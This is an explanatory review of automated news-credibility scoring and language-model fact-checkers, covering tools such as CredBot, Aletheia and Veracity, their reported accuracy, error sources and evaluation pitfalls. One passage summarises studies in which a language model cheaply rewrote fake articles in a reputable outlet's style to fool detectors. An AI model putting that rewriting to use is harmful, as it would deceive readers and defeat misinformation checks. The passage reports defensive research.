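Danila, Moreno-Schneider and Rehm (2022), in *Automatic Assessment of Online Content Credibility*, built a similar score from formality, neutrality, transparency and layout, and tested it on 250 articles from known fake news sites and 200 from established newspapers. The real articles scored only 4.9% higher on average. Punctuation separated the two groups best, followed by whether the page used a serif typeface. The fake news articles scored higher for pictures and for the share of links that led to other sites. One article from a conspiracy site, which had a named author, many quotations and links, and few spelling mistakes, scored 7.98 out of 10. Only 3.5% of the real articles scored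 above 8. Two Al Jazeera reports scored low because they had no byline, few links and no video.

### What language models changed

The systems above count proxies for good journalism, such as quotation marks, but they can't determine whether the people quoted support the article's claim. A language model can at least attempt to assess this, and the developer doesn't need to train a separate detector for each signal.

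In *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023) ask a model 19 questions about an article, one at a time. The model answers yes, no or unsure, and every "yes" counts against the article. The questions cover, for example, whether the article lacks evidence, cites no experts or has a headline that stresses something different from the body. For the water story, a model would probably answer "yes" on sensationalism and "no" on missing documents, since the article links to the laboratory report.

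The easiest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, but this counts overlapping questions, such as those on sensationalism and emotional language, more than once. The researchers' system, PASTEL, instead estimates each question's weight from statistical patterns in the answers, without labels showing which articles are true. On four datasets, it scored 38.3% higher than a model asked only whether the article was misinformation, and it reached 86.7% of the performance of a classifier trained on labelled articles. PASTEL scored 63% higher than that classifier when the classifier was trained on one kind of news, such as politics, and tested on another, such as celebrity gossip.

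Separate questions therefore seem to transfer better to new subjects than learned vocabulary does. However, some of them can't be answered from the article's text. One is whether other reputable outlets have reported the story, which a model without web search can answer only from memory or by guessing.

On familiar material, newer models add much less. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) compared 17 classifiers on short items about COVID-19, using F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. Logistic regression on word counts scored 0.921, and a fine-tuned Llama language model scored 0.939. Logistic regression is far cheaper to run and may be good enough for a developer whose users ask about one stable topic.

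It also returns the same score every time, which language models may not. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, resubmitted 249 true articles that DeepSeek-V3.2 had called fake, using the same prompt and a randomness setting of zero. The model changed its verdict on 94. Two readers who check the same article could therefore get opposite answers.

### What CredBot's "almost 80%" measures

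Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility on the Web*, present CredBot, a Chrome extension built on the language model GPT-4o-mini. They report almost 80% accuracy in flagging low-quality content. CredBot starts when the user visits a site, and the user can then ask its chatbot questions. It takes a screenshot, extracts the homepage's text and picks five statements to verify. It then searches the web for each statement, gives the model the top three results and asks for a rating of high, medium or low credibility, so the verdict depends on search results as well as the site's own text.

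The researchers originally defined four groups of signals: credible information, language, transparency, and advertising. To decide how much weight to give each group, two researchers scored 12 websites by hand and compared the scores with MBFC's ratings. Only credible information predicted them, so CredBot bases its verdict on that group and shows the other three as background. Twelve sites are too few to show that the other groups don't matter, but the result fits the weak performance of language signals in the earlier systems.

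The researchers ran CredBot seven times on a test set of 45 websites of seven types, all with MBFC ratings. It gave the right rating to 77.1% of low-credibility sites, 68.6% of medium ones and 73.3% of high ones. The "almost 80%" is the first of these figures, the recall for low-credibility websites. It doesn't measure how often a "low" verdict is correct. It also doesn't measure accuracy on individual articles, because CredBot rated whole sites.

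The errors were concentrated in a few types of site. CredBot was right every time about pro-science, conspiracy and pseudoscience sites, but only 54.8% of the time about centre-leaning sites and 50% of the time about impostors, which imitate real local newspapers. It rated one impostor, the "Dartmouth Times", as highly credible because it found references to credible sources and factual reports on subjects such as local gas prices. MBFC gives the site a low rating because most of its content comes from an algorithm. Each type had only about six sites on average, so one different site could have changed these percentages a lot, and running the test seven times does not make the sample larger.

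CredBot's prompt included a statement that the model had a left-leaning bias and an instruction to stay neutral. Zhang and colleagues report that CredBot still tended to rate right-leaning sources as more biased. They had not yet tested it with users.

### Sober falsehoods and angry truths

The main objection to scoring text is that an article's style doesn't establish whether it is true. The examples of the toned-down water story and the angry blog post used invented numbers, but researchers have found both errors in real classifiers.

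False news stories may read differently from true ones. Srba and colleagues cite a study of Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who fabricated stories. Blair's false articles contained less information and sounded less confident than his true ones, perhaps because a writer without facts has fewer details to give. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the author and newspaper were the same throughout, but it covers only one reporter.

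Larger tests are less encouraging. Lai cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which writing style separated extremely partisan news from mainstream news fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but fake news from real news poorly (F1 of 0.46). Das and Dodge also tried their classifiers on short statements by politicians, which fact-checkers had sorted into six grades from "true" to "pants on fire". BERT, an older language model they had trained on such statements, picked the right grade 25.1% of the time, compared with about 21% for answering "half true" every time.

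Trained classifiers may do well in testing because the training and test articles share the same superficial patterns. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reversed those patterns in *Truth over Tricks*. In one test, most false items in the training data had a negative tone and most true ones a positive tone, while the test data had the opposite pattern. One detector's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on social media rumours, but only from 90% to 85% on political articles checked by PolitiFact. When the researchers reversed how predictable the wording was, accuracy on celebrity news fell from 79.1% to 25.6%. These are worst cases, since real news seldom reverses a pattern so completely, but they show that a good test score can depend on tone or wording.

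A publisher of false stories can now change their style deliberately and cheaply. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which a language model rewrote fake articles in the style of a reputable outlet but kept the false claims. The rewriting cost a few cents per article and lowered the F1 of trained detectors by up to 38%.

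Singh and colleagues used articles from the same project to test three small open models that had no special training in detecting fake news. The fake articles imitated CNN or the New York Times, and the real ones imitated the National Enquirer or the Sun. On one dataset, Llama 3's accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 37.1% in the hardest version of the test, worse than tossing a coin. The models' confidence stayed near 95%, so a tool that displayed it would not have alerted users to the problem.

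Because the test disguised both kinds of article at once, the accuracy figures don't show which disguise lowered accuracy more. Two other results suggest it was the tabloid style. When GPT-3.5 rewrote articles in a neutral or objective tone, the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy barely changed, but sensational and emotional rewrites cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level. In the cases the researchers checked, the two hardest versions of the test were those in which real news imitated the National Enquirer, whichever newspaper the fakes imitated. Trained detectors may therefore be easier to fool with false articles written in a sober tone, while prompted models may be more likely to reject true articles written in a sensational or emotional one. The evidence about prompted models is limited, because one model wrote all the rewrites and may have made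 its sensational versions unusually alike.

Ordinary machine editing hurts detectors less than deliberate disguise does. Das and Dodge had three language models paraphrase their COVID-19 items, both true and false. In the worst case, F1 fell from 0.930 to 0.877 for BERT and from 0.921 to 0.866 for logistic regression on word counts. The paraphrases sometimes changed a text's emotional tone even when they kept its meaning, which may explain part of the drop. Lai cites a 2023 study in which detectors called true news fake after a language model had paraphrased it, so an accurate story that a reporter polished with AI could also be flagged as fake.

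Stronger models still make mistakes on true stories, but some make far fewer. Lai tested four models current in early 2026 on the text of 1,421 true entertainment articles and 379 true hard-news articles. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment articles and 12.1% of the hard-news articles fake, and DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% and 7.4% fake. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely called either kind of article fake, with no real difference between the two kinds. But the articles came from a dataset published by 2020, so the models may have drawn on training data about some of the events.

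When Lai had 50 of the entertainment articles rewritten as hard news, the share that GPT-5.2 labelled fake rose from 22% to 32%, so style alone does not explain the difference. The models' explanations often described claims about private lives as impossible to verify, or entertainment reporting in general as untrustworthy. Telling DeepSeek that it was an entertainment fact-checker corrected about half of its false alarms, but similar instructions hardly helped GPT-5.2. Developers would therefore have to retest such a fix whenever they changed models.

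Some tools also treat machine-written text as a warning sign, and there is some evidence to support this. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) describes a manual review of 200 newspaper articles, half of which a detector had labelled AI-generated and half human-written. Reviewers found at least one invented claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. But reviewers found no invented claims in the other 59% of the AI-labelled articles, and *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) points out that a machine-written paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. A checker should therefore report whether a person or a machine wrote a text separately from whether the text is true.

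### Showing signals without a verdict

Defenders of credibility signals can accept all this and reply that a signal can be useful even if it doesn't show whether an article is correct. For example, it is useful to know that an article relies on unnamed sources.

The Assistant in the InVID-WeVerify verification plug-in takes this approach. The plug-in is a Chrome extension for journalists and fact-checkers, and it has more than 140,000 users. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Assistant works. The user submits a link, and a server extracts the page's text, images and links. The extension then sends these to several services at once. One looks for matching claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, and another checks the site and its links against lists of known sources. Five classifiers analyse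 the text, and the Assistant shows their results in separate tabs, without an overall "fake" or "real" label.

| Signal | What the user sees | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The angles from which the article presents its subject, such as health or security | 0.60 |
| Genre | Objective reporting, opinion or satire | 0.49 |
| Persuasion techniques | Sentences that use any of 23 techniques | 0.24 |
| Subjectivity | Subjective sentences and their share of the text | 0.78 |
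| Machine-generated text | How much of the text a machine probably wrote | 0.85 |

The subjectivity figure is for English, and the others are averages over several languages. For four of the signals, the Assistant highlights the sentences behind the result, and a slider lets the user hide less certain highlights. In the water story, it might highlight "furious insiders" as loaded wording. A journalist can then judge whether the phrase matters, which is impossible with only a score of 0.475.

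This makes errors easier to notice, but it doesn't make the detectors accurate. The persuasion detector's F1 is 0.24 when every technique counts equally, which lets rare techniques pull it down, and only 0.42 when common techniques count for more. A user who sees ten highlighted sentences may still conclude that the article is propaganda, even though many of the highlights are wrong. Users said they needed explanations of what each classifier measures, so Milner and colleagues added them as pop-ups. Among 72 people surveyed at a fact-checking conference, average satisfaction with the Assistant was 3.56 out of 5.

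Those users check news for a living, and ordinary readers may respond differently. Srba and colleagues describe a study of 28 signals in which links, publisher and author contributed most to people's credibility judgements. Academics and students also ranked fallacies, partisanship and clickbait headlines highly, but social media users did not consider them important. A tool for the general public should probably first show the signals that readers can check themselves. For the water story, it would show a line such as "links to a laboratory report", with the link beside it. A reader who opened the report would see that it lists only one school.

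## Checking claims against web evidence with a language model

Some checkers do that reading for the user. To check the claim about four schools, a language model searches the web for pages on the subject, compares them with the claim and returns a verdict. A page of test results can show that the number is wrong, which the *Courier*'s good rating and the tone of its story can't do.

### How Aletheia checks a claim

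Aletheia, the Chrome extension by Sallami and Aïmeur, makes a good example because they have published its prompts and settings. Each request goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 reduces the submitted text to a single key claim.
2. GPT-4 writes a Google query for that claim.
3. Google returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a snippet of text.
4. The program drops any result from a blacklist of 1,044 unreliable domains.
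5. GPT-4 looks at each remaining result separately and labels it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it, with a reason.
6. Another call to GPT-4 combines the labels and reasons into a verdict of "real", "fake" or "not enough information", with a confidence score from 0 to 100.
7. If the verdict is "not enough information" or the confidence is below 50, Aletheia writes a new query and searches again, for up to three rounds in all.
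8. GPT-4 writes an explanation for the user.

In step 5, a page with no information about the claim counts as unrelated, not as contradicting it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks what a language model writes about encyclopedic subjects, uses the same rule. Without this rule, a model tends to treat a lack of information as contradiction and labels too many claims false.

Suppose a reader submits the *Courier*'s story. GPT-4 extracts the claim "Tests found lead above the legal limit in the water of four Marlow Bay schools". The table shows two rounds of this invented example. Aletheia keeps the evidence from earlier rounds, so the counts are cumulative.

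| | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Marlow Bay four schools lead water | Marlow Bay school water laboratory results |
| Results kept | 9 (one blacklisted) | 19 |
| Supporting | 3: the *Courier*'s article and two copies | 4: a third copy |
| Contradicting | 0 | 2: the laboratory and the school district, which both name one school |
| Unrelated | 6 | 13 |
| Verdict | Not enough information, 40 | Fake, 85 |

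By the end, four pages support the claim and two contradict it, so simply counting pages would have produced a verdict of "true". GPT-4 can avoid this mistake if it detects that all four supporting pages contain the same article, but its prompt gives no instructions for identifying copies or for deciding how much weight to give a laboratory compared with a newspaper.

The correct verdict also depended on GPT-4's low confidence in round 1. If GPT-4 had answered "real" with a confidence of 60, Aletheia would have stopped before finding the laboratory's figures. A model can report high confidence without having been given the right pages. In the style-rewriting tests, too, the models' confidence stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply.

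The published prompt for the explanation gives GPT-4 the claim, the verdict and the confidence score, but none of the evidence. The reasons GPT-4 generates may therefore not be the ones that produced the verdict.

### Aletheia's accuracy

Sallami and Aïmeur tested the pipeline on 744 items from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

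F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Aletheia's F1 was 0.85 on real items and 0.83 on fake ones, while GPT-4 without retrieval scored 0.57 and 0.55. The precision and recall the researchers list for GPT-4 give an F1 of about 0.56 on both kinds of item, but this discrepancy is small compared with the gain of nearly 0.3.

The first search accounts for most of the gain. A version that searched only once scored 0.80 and 0.79, so the extra rounds added about 0.05. Scores stopped improving after the third round. A check takes 8 to 17 seconds, and controversial claims tend to take longer because they often need more rounds.

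Aletheia's performance also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-3.5, it labelled 99% of the real items correctly but caught only 59% of the fake ones, because it tended to call items real. STEEL, the strongest rival system in the test, runs on GPT-3.5 and scored 0.78 and 0.72. With the same model, Aletheia scored 0.82 and 0.74, so most of its lead over STEEL on fake items came from using GPT-4.

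PolitiFact had already published its verdicts on the test items, and the researchers describe no filter to keep those articles out of the search results. Aletheia may therefore have retrieved some of those verdicts instead of inferring them from other evidence.

### What newer models achieve

Several groups have tested models newer than GPT-4, with and without evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o alone and for InFact, a search system built on it. Both were tested on AVeriTeC, a collection of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 on claims from chatbots' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested GPT-5.4 with live web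 search on 95 claims about science, history, medicine and other subjects.

| Model | Claims | Measure | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AVeriTeC development set | Accuracy | 53.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,738 from chatbot answers | Average F1 | 0.549 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The same 1,738 | Average F1 | 0.600 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95 on general subjects | Accuracy | 96.8% | 97.9% |

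Evidence helped every model, but the scores depend heavily on the claims. GPT-5.4 could answer almost all of Yang's claims from memory, so searching could add little. The Japanese claims are probably closer to what users would submit, but even those scores are optimistic, because a live search would sometimes miss the passage that the annotators had relied on. Niwa and colleagues made sure that this passage was in the pages they supplied, up to ten per claim.

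The AVeriTeC result is less impressive than it looks because fact-checkers mostly write about false claims. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66% on a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims. The 2025 AVeriTeC competition was stricter and counted a correct verdict only if the system's evidence also matched the reference evidence well enough (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winner scored 0.33 and took 54 seconds per claim, according to *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), while the fastest system took 7 seconds and scored 0.20. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) points out that the rules allowed only open models on modest hardware, so stronger systems exist.

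Giving a language model a search tool doesn't always make it better at checking claims. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to grade more than 6,000 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. Without search, the standard models had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but two Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. Models built to reason at length gained only 0.06 on average from search. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which will probably score higher, but they still can't use a page that their search doesn't return.

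### Veracity

Veracity is a free-standing claim checker that opened to the public in 2026. That May, the Canadian Senate added it to its resources for senators and their staff, according to *Transparent AI to verify information* (2026), an article by IVADO, the Montreal research consortium that supports the project. The user pastes in a headline, an excerpt or a claim. Veracity first draws on the knowledge stored in its language model, Meta's Llama 3.3. It then consults web sources and gives more weight to those with higher credibility ratings, such as major news agencies.

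The result is a score from 0% (false or completely unreliable) to 100%, with an explanation and a list of sources. According to the technical paper, *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025), the model searches only if it considers a search necessary, and the tool recommends sharing a claim only if it scores above 60%. Skipping the search saves time on settled facts but is risky for news, because the facts may have changed since the model was trained.

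Veracity reports that it could not verify a claim, that the available sources are unreliable, or that the claim is probably inaccurate. It avoids calling a claim "completely false" because the team wants to encourage people to check for themselves, according to Jean-François Godbout, who co-leads the project. These messages are more informative than the score, since a score of 50% could mean that good sources disagree or that there are hardly any sources.

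Its makers are open about several limits:

- Coverage is weaker in French. In one demonstration, Wikipedia topped the list of most credible sources, and repeating the test in English brought up sources that the French version had missed.
- The same claim can get slightly different results when a user submits it again.
- Veracity struggles with questions that depend on a date but don't state one.
- The source ratings are fixed and come from earlier research. Reddit once turned up among the sources, to Godbout's surprise.

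Curtis and colleagues report no test of Veracity's accuracy. They built the tool on a design by Tian and colleagues, who found that a search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on simple claims based on Wikipedia. That suggests the approach can work, but users can't know how often claims with a Veracity score of 80% are true.

### Where the errors arise

An accuracy score doesn't show a developer which part of a checker to fix. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a checker built on Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters. They ran every claim twice, first with the checker searching small collections that contained only the passages annotators had used as evidence, then with it searching all of Wikipedia or, for the 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a large archive of web pages.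 Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower in the second run, depending on the dataset.

| Type of error | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| A page that annotators cited was missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed some of the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| The search found the evidence, but the program didn't pass all of it to the model | 2 | 3 |
| The model had all the evidence and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
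| The right answer was "not enough information" (Wikipedia claims) | 16 | 51 |
| Technical failure on other claims | 4 | 2 |
| Untraceable | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **78** | **142** |

The table shows where evidence was lost, but that loss isn't always the reason the verdict was wrong, because another page may have provided enough evidence. For the AVeriTeC claims, "all the evidence" in the second run means only that the model saw at least one passage from every cited page.

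**The claim and the query.** Mistakes can begin before the search. If GPT-4 shortens "tests this month found lead" to "tests found lead", the search may return results from 2019. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time. *CAAFC* (2026) describes a similar problem in test data, where Google's evidence and the dataset's evidence came from different dates. A browser extension can often avoid date mismatches by sending the article's publication date with the claim. This would also help Veracity, which has trouble with undated questions.

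Searching again for missing evidence helped much less in tests by Pavlíček and colleagues than in Aletheia's test. They tried several ways of letting the model ask follow-up questions. On the full collections, one method gained 1 to 4 points in one run and showed no clear gain in another. An agent that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim instead of one, and on 714 new claims it scored 1.5 points lower than a single search, a difference that could be due to chance. Aletheia may have benefited more because it could search the live web and because GPT-4 may write better follow-up queries than a 9-billion-parameter model. Developers should measure the gain from extra searches before making users wait for them.

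Sometimes the evidence needed to check a claim doesn't exist yet. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 737 world news events from November 2025 and 4,392 claims about them. Human reviewers decided which claims the available evidence could settle. With only evidence from at least three days before the headline, 84% of the claims were ambiguous. The share was 36% on the day of the headline and still 34% three days later, mostly because the researchers had deliberately included many claims that would stay ambiguous. The best of 22 models scored 72.4%.

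These figures suggest that evidence about major world news appears quickly. Evidence about local news probably takes longer. On the morning the *Courier* publishes its story, the only pages about lead in Marlow Bay's schools may be the story and its copies. Some claims can never be checked against web evidence, because only the person or organisation involved has the information.

The search results can also include misleading pages. A blacklist excludes known unreliable sites but misses new ones, and Sallami and Aïmeur acknowledge that a static list may not keep up. False stories often spread across many sites, which makes them look independently confirmed. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that automated fact-checking has not traditionally included judging sources, and describes systems that run a second search to assess each source's credibility.

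A model can have the right page and still give the wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model read a sentence about the holiday honouring them and reasoned that this refuted the claim, but then gave the verdict "supported". In their comparison of ten models, eight made this kind of mistake at least once. A program can catch it by comparing the verdict with the labels the model gave to individual passages.

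Some of the checker's safeguards made it less accurate. One rule required extra proof for claims that reported what somebody had said. It identified these claims by words such as "declared" and "states", so it treated "35% of revenue goes to states" as a quotation. On the AVeriTeC claims, the safeguards together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65. Developers should record the verdict before and after each rule, because otherwise the errors these rules cause look like excessive caution by the model.

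**Repeated requests.** Like Veracity, other checkers can also give different answers to the same request. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model identical requests a second time, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed, even with randomness set to zero. A tool can store its verdict on a claim and show it to everyone who asks. For breaking news, it should also show the time of the check and search again after a few hours.

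### Open web or vetted sources

Aletheia searches the open web minus a blacklist. NewsGuard AI instead uses an allowlist and answers only from approved outlets. The main advantage of an allowlist is that it keeps out bad sites nobody has blacklisted yet, but its main drawback is limited coverage. Niwa and colleagues allowed only 1,397 domains, including those of government offices, listed companies and newspapers. Their annotators could not settle 29% of the claims, although they had pages to look at for nearly every claim. A real tool would probably do somewhat better, because the researchers also left out fact-checking sites and PDF files, and a document like the *Courier*'s laboratory report could easily be a PDF.

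The most restrictive choice is a database of finished fact-checks. DeVerna and colleagues built one from summaries of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. The right article was among the first three results 96% of the time, and GPT-4o's F1 rose to 0.90. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so the model mainly had to match the claim to a summary and copy the verdict. This is useful when a fact-checker has already checked the claim, but it can't help with a new story. The database also raised the F1 of GPT-4o with web search by 0.16, so it seems best to look in a fact-check archive first and search the web if nothing matches.

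A tool can also rate sources without excluding most of them. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) presents a system that filters results by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings and then reads the full page, since a snippet often lacks needed context. *VeraCT Scan* (2024) describes a trained classifier that combines each publisher's rating with a label for whether its page supports the claim. The classifier is less flexible than a language model at giving the final verdict, but it always produces the same result from the same labels and ratings.

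Any system that rates sources by outlet would favour the *Courier* over an obscure laboratory. So for claims about test results, court rulings or official statistics, a checker should give the original document more weight than news reports about it, and count all copies of an article as one source.

### One claim or the whole article

Aletheia checks only the key claim, which keeps the wait short and gives the user a verdict on one specific statement. As with BRENDA, the user may still mistake this for a verdict on the whole article, and GPT-4 may pick the wrong claim. The extension should at least show which claim it checked.

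Checking every claim takes much longer. The chatbot answers that Niwa and colleagues used contained about 11 claims each. At Aletheia's speed, checking an article with 11 claims one at a time would take one and a half to three minutes. Checking them in parallel is faster but costs just as much.

An overall score for the article can also mislead. Only a quarter of the claims in the Japanese test directly answered the question, and all six models did worse on those than on supporting details. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 77% of the details correctly but only 67% of the main claims. If news articles follow the same pattern, a checker could correctly confirm the *Courier*'s dates, names and council vote, miss the error about the four schools, and report that the article is almost entirely accurate.

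Showing a small model each claim without the surrounding article is also safer. When Niwa and colleagues included the article's text, one open model labeled 93% of claims "supported", up from 54%, as if it were treating the article as evidence for the claims in it. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. A reasonable compromise is to check the headline claim first, show that result, and let the user select other sentences to check.

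### A forced verdict or "not enough information"

A tool that must always answer "true" or "false" will guess when the evidence is missing. Letting it abstain should prevent some errors, but leaves some users without an answer. Two figures describe this trade-off. Coverage is the share of claims that get a verdict, and selective accuracy is the share of those verdicts that are right.

In Yang's test, GPT-5.4 with ordinary web search had to judge all 95 claims and got 93 right. A version with more tools and an "uncertain" option judged 89 and got 87 right. Both versions made two errors, so abstaining on six claims brought no benefit. But these claims were easy for GPT-5.4, and abstaining matters most when the evidence is weak.

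Models are not good at recognising such cases. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites a study of 20 leading models in which training to reason at length made them 24% worse, on average, at declining unanswerable questions. Pavlíček and colleagues traced similar errors in a fact-checker. When the small collections contained little or nothing about a claim, the model usually answered "not enough information", and it was right on 49 of 65 claims. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it found related pages, gave a definite verdict on most of the same claims, and was right on 14. Some of those definite verdicts may have been justified, because the researchers did not check whether Wikipedia contained evidence that the annotators had missed.

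The model also abstained when it should have answered. In several cases it had evidence that a claim came from a satirical website but replied that the evidence did not address the event itself. In others it did not divide one number by another to check a percentage. A prompt that states which inferences are acceptable might prevent some of these errors.

A third option is to have a person check the model's decisions. A platform at Georgetown University that checks whether text is true or false does this for every decision, according to TrueMedia's *Tools* page. Human review should catch many errors, but it is hard to offer to a large public that expects an answer in seconds.

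There is a strong case for letting a news checker answer "not enough information", because users will often ask about stories that are only hours old. But that answer shouldn't cover every kind of uncertainty. Aletheia uses it both when evidence is missing and when sources conflict, while AVeriTeC has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence. On the morning of the *Courier*'s story, the most useful answer would be that every page found so far repeats the *Courier*'s report, with the time of the search and a link to the laboratory's website.

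## Measuring accuracy before release

A developer can measure a checker's accuracy only by testing it on items whose correct verdicts are known, and the score depends heavily on how the developer chooses those items. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a simple classifier that correctly labeled 99.1% of the test articles in a widely used collection of real and fake news. The same classifier correctly labeled 52.0% of short political statements that PolitiFact had checked, while a program that always answered "real" would have scored 56.4%. The statements differ from the articles in length as well as source, but a classifier that had learned to detect falsehood should still have done better.

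### A test procedure

1. Collect items like those users will submit. The best source is a random sample of real requests from a trial version, with the users' permission. It will contain bare headlines, opinion columns and paywalled links, which should stay in because the released tool will have to handle them.
2. Have two people label each item independently, without seeing the tool's verdict, and let a third settle disagreements. They need a "not enough information" label for items that nobody can settle yet.
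3. Divide the items into a training set for fitting a classifier, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final measurement. A tool built on a ready-made language model can do without the training set but still needs the other two.
4. Choose the threshold, the prompts and the number of searches on the validation set, and write them down before opening the test set.
5. Run the whole tool on the test set, from the submitted link to the displayed verdict. Count the errors on true items separately from the errors on false ones, and count failed downloads too.

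Many researchers take their items from fact-checkers' archives instead. That is cheaper, but the wording can reveal the verdict. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had published in late 2025 and removed any that began with phrases such as "a fake video". They also removed incomplete sentences, which makes sense for comparing language models, but a test of a finished tool should keep them because users will paste them in.

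Outlet ratings make poor labels for testing a checker that judges individual articles. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) describes a Daily Mail report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate and similar to the BBC's, but it was labelled unreliable because of the Daily Mail's rating. For *Yesterday's News* (2024), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova read 157 articles from both reliable and unreliable outlets, and only 30 seemed non-credible when judged on their own.

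Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results also inflates the score. When Verma tested the classifier on news about new subjects, its F1 was 0.807 with the original threshold and would have been 0.889 with the best possible one. A developer could not have known the best threshold before the test, so reporting the higher figure would overstate the tool's performance. Sallami and Aïmeur made a milder version of this mistake with Aletheia. They chose three rounds of searching by comparing scores on the same items they used to report its accuracy.

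### The same outlets in training and test data

When a developer splits articles at random, most outlets end up in both the training and the test set, and a classifier can score well by recognising their house styles. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect with RoBERTa, a language model they trained to classify news articles from 2018. With a random split, it was right 96.9% of the time. When they put all of an outlet's articles in the same set, average accuracy fell to 80.4%. Across five different divisions of the outlets, accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90%, where guessing would score 50%.

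They then shuffled the ratings among the outlets, so that the labels "reliable" and "unreliable" no longer meant anything, and trained RoBERTa again with a random split. It still scored 95.0%, which it could only have done by memorising which label went with which outlet.

Verhoeven and colleagues ran a larger test on 4.2 million articles from 488 outlets, after masking outlets' mentions of themselves. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. The coefficient fell from 0.48 on familiar outlets to 0.37 on outlets that were not in the training data. The variety of the training data probably kept the drop small. When they trained only on the most prolific outlet in each category, the drop averaged 0.5.

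The developer has to hold out whole outlets, as *TRACE* (2025) does by assigning 80% of sources, with all their articles, to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. Splitting by date does not solve the problem, because an outlet's style changes slowly. RoBERTa showed no clear decline on articles from the following year, and Verma's classifier performed almost as well on later articles. The validation set needs separate outlets as much as the test set does. Verma also trained a small language model, DistilBERT, whose F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the same pool as its training data. On new subjects, it labelled almost everything fake and its F1 was 0.26.

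Sometimes the collection is too easy to classify. All the real articles in Verma's collection came from Reuters, and the fake ones came from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A program given only the subject heading, such as "worldnews", classified every article correctly. Removing the headings, the Reuters name and thousands of duplicates lowered F1 only from 0.994 to 0.981, because words such as "said" and "video" still distinguished a news agency from a website. Before trusting a high score, a developer should test a crude program on only the headlines or the subject headings. If its score is close to the real tool's, the test is probably measuring something other than credibility.

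Language models are also harder to test because their training data may include an outlet's articles or descriptions of the outlet. On a smaller sample, DeepSeek's reasoning model had a Matthews coefficient of 0.52, against 0.41 for the trained classifier. But its written reasoning often referred to the reputations of publishers quoted in the articles, so Verhoeven and colleagues think the test overestimates how well the model would handle unfamiliar publishers.

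### Finding the answer in the search results

A checker that searches the web can find the fact-check that supplied a test claim's label and copy its verdict. Aletheia may have done this in its test. Sallami and Aïmeur don't mention filtering out these fact-checks or other pages published after the claim.

Blocking the one article that supplied the label is not enough. *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024) points out that other organisations often check the same claim or repeat the verdict. Several studies have used stricter filters:

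- *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025), which presents a test collection called QuanTemp++, blocks more than 150 fact-checking domains and limits the search to pages from before the claim.
- *ClaimCheck* also accepts only pages from before the claim's date. However, some of the rival systems in its comparison could not be restricted in this way.
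- *RAEGNet* (2026) removes fact-checks, reposts, near-copies and any page that states a verdict on the claim, using lists of words such as "debunked" in English and Chinese.

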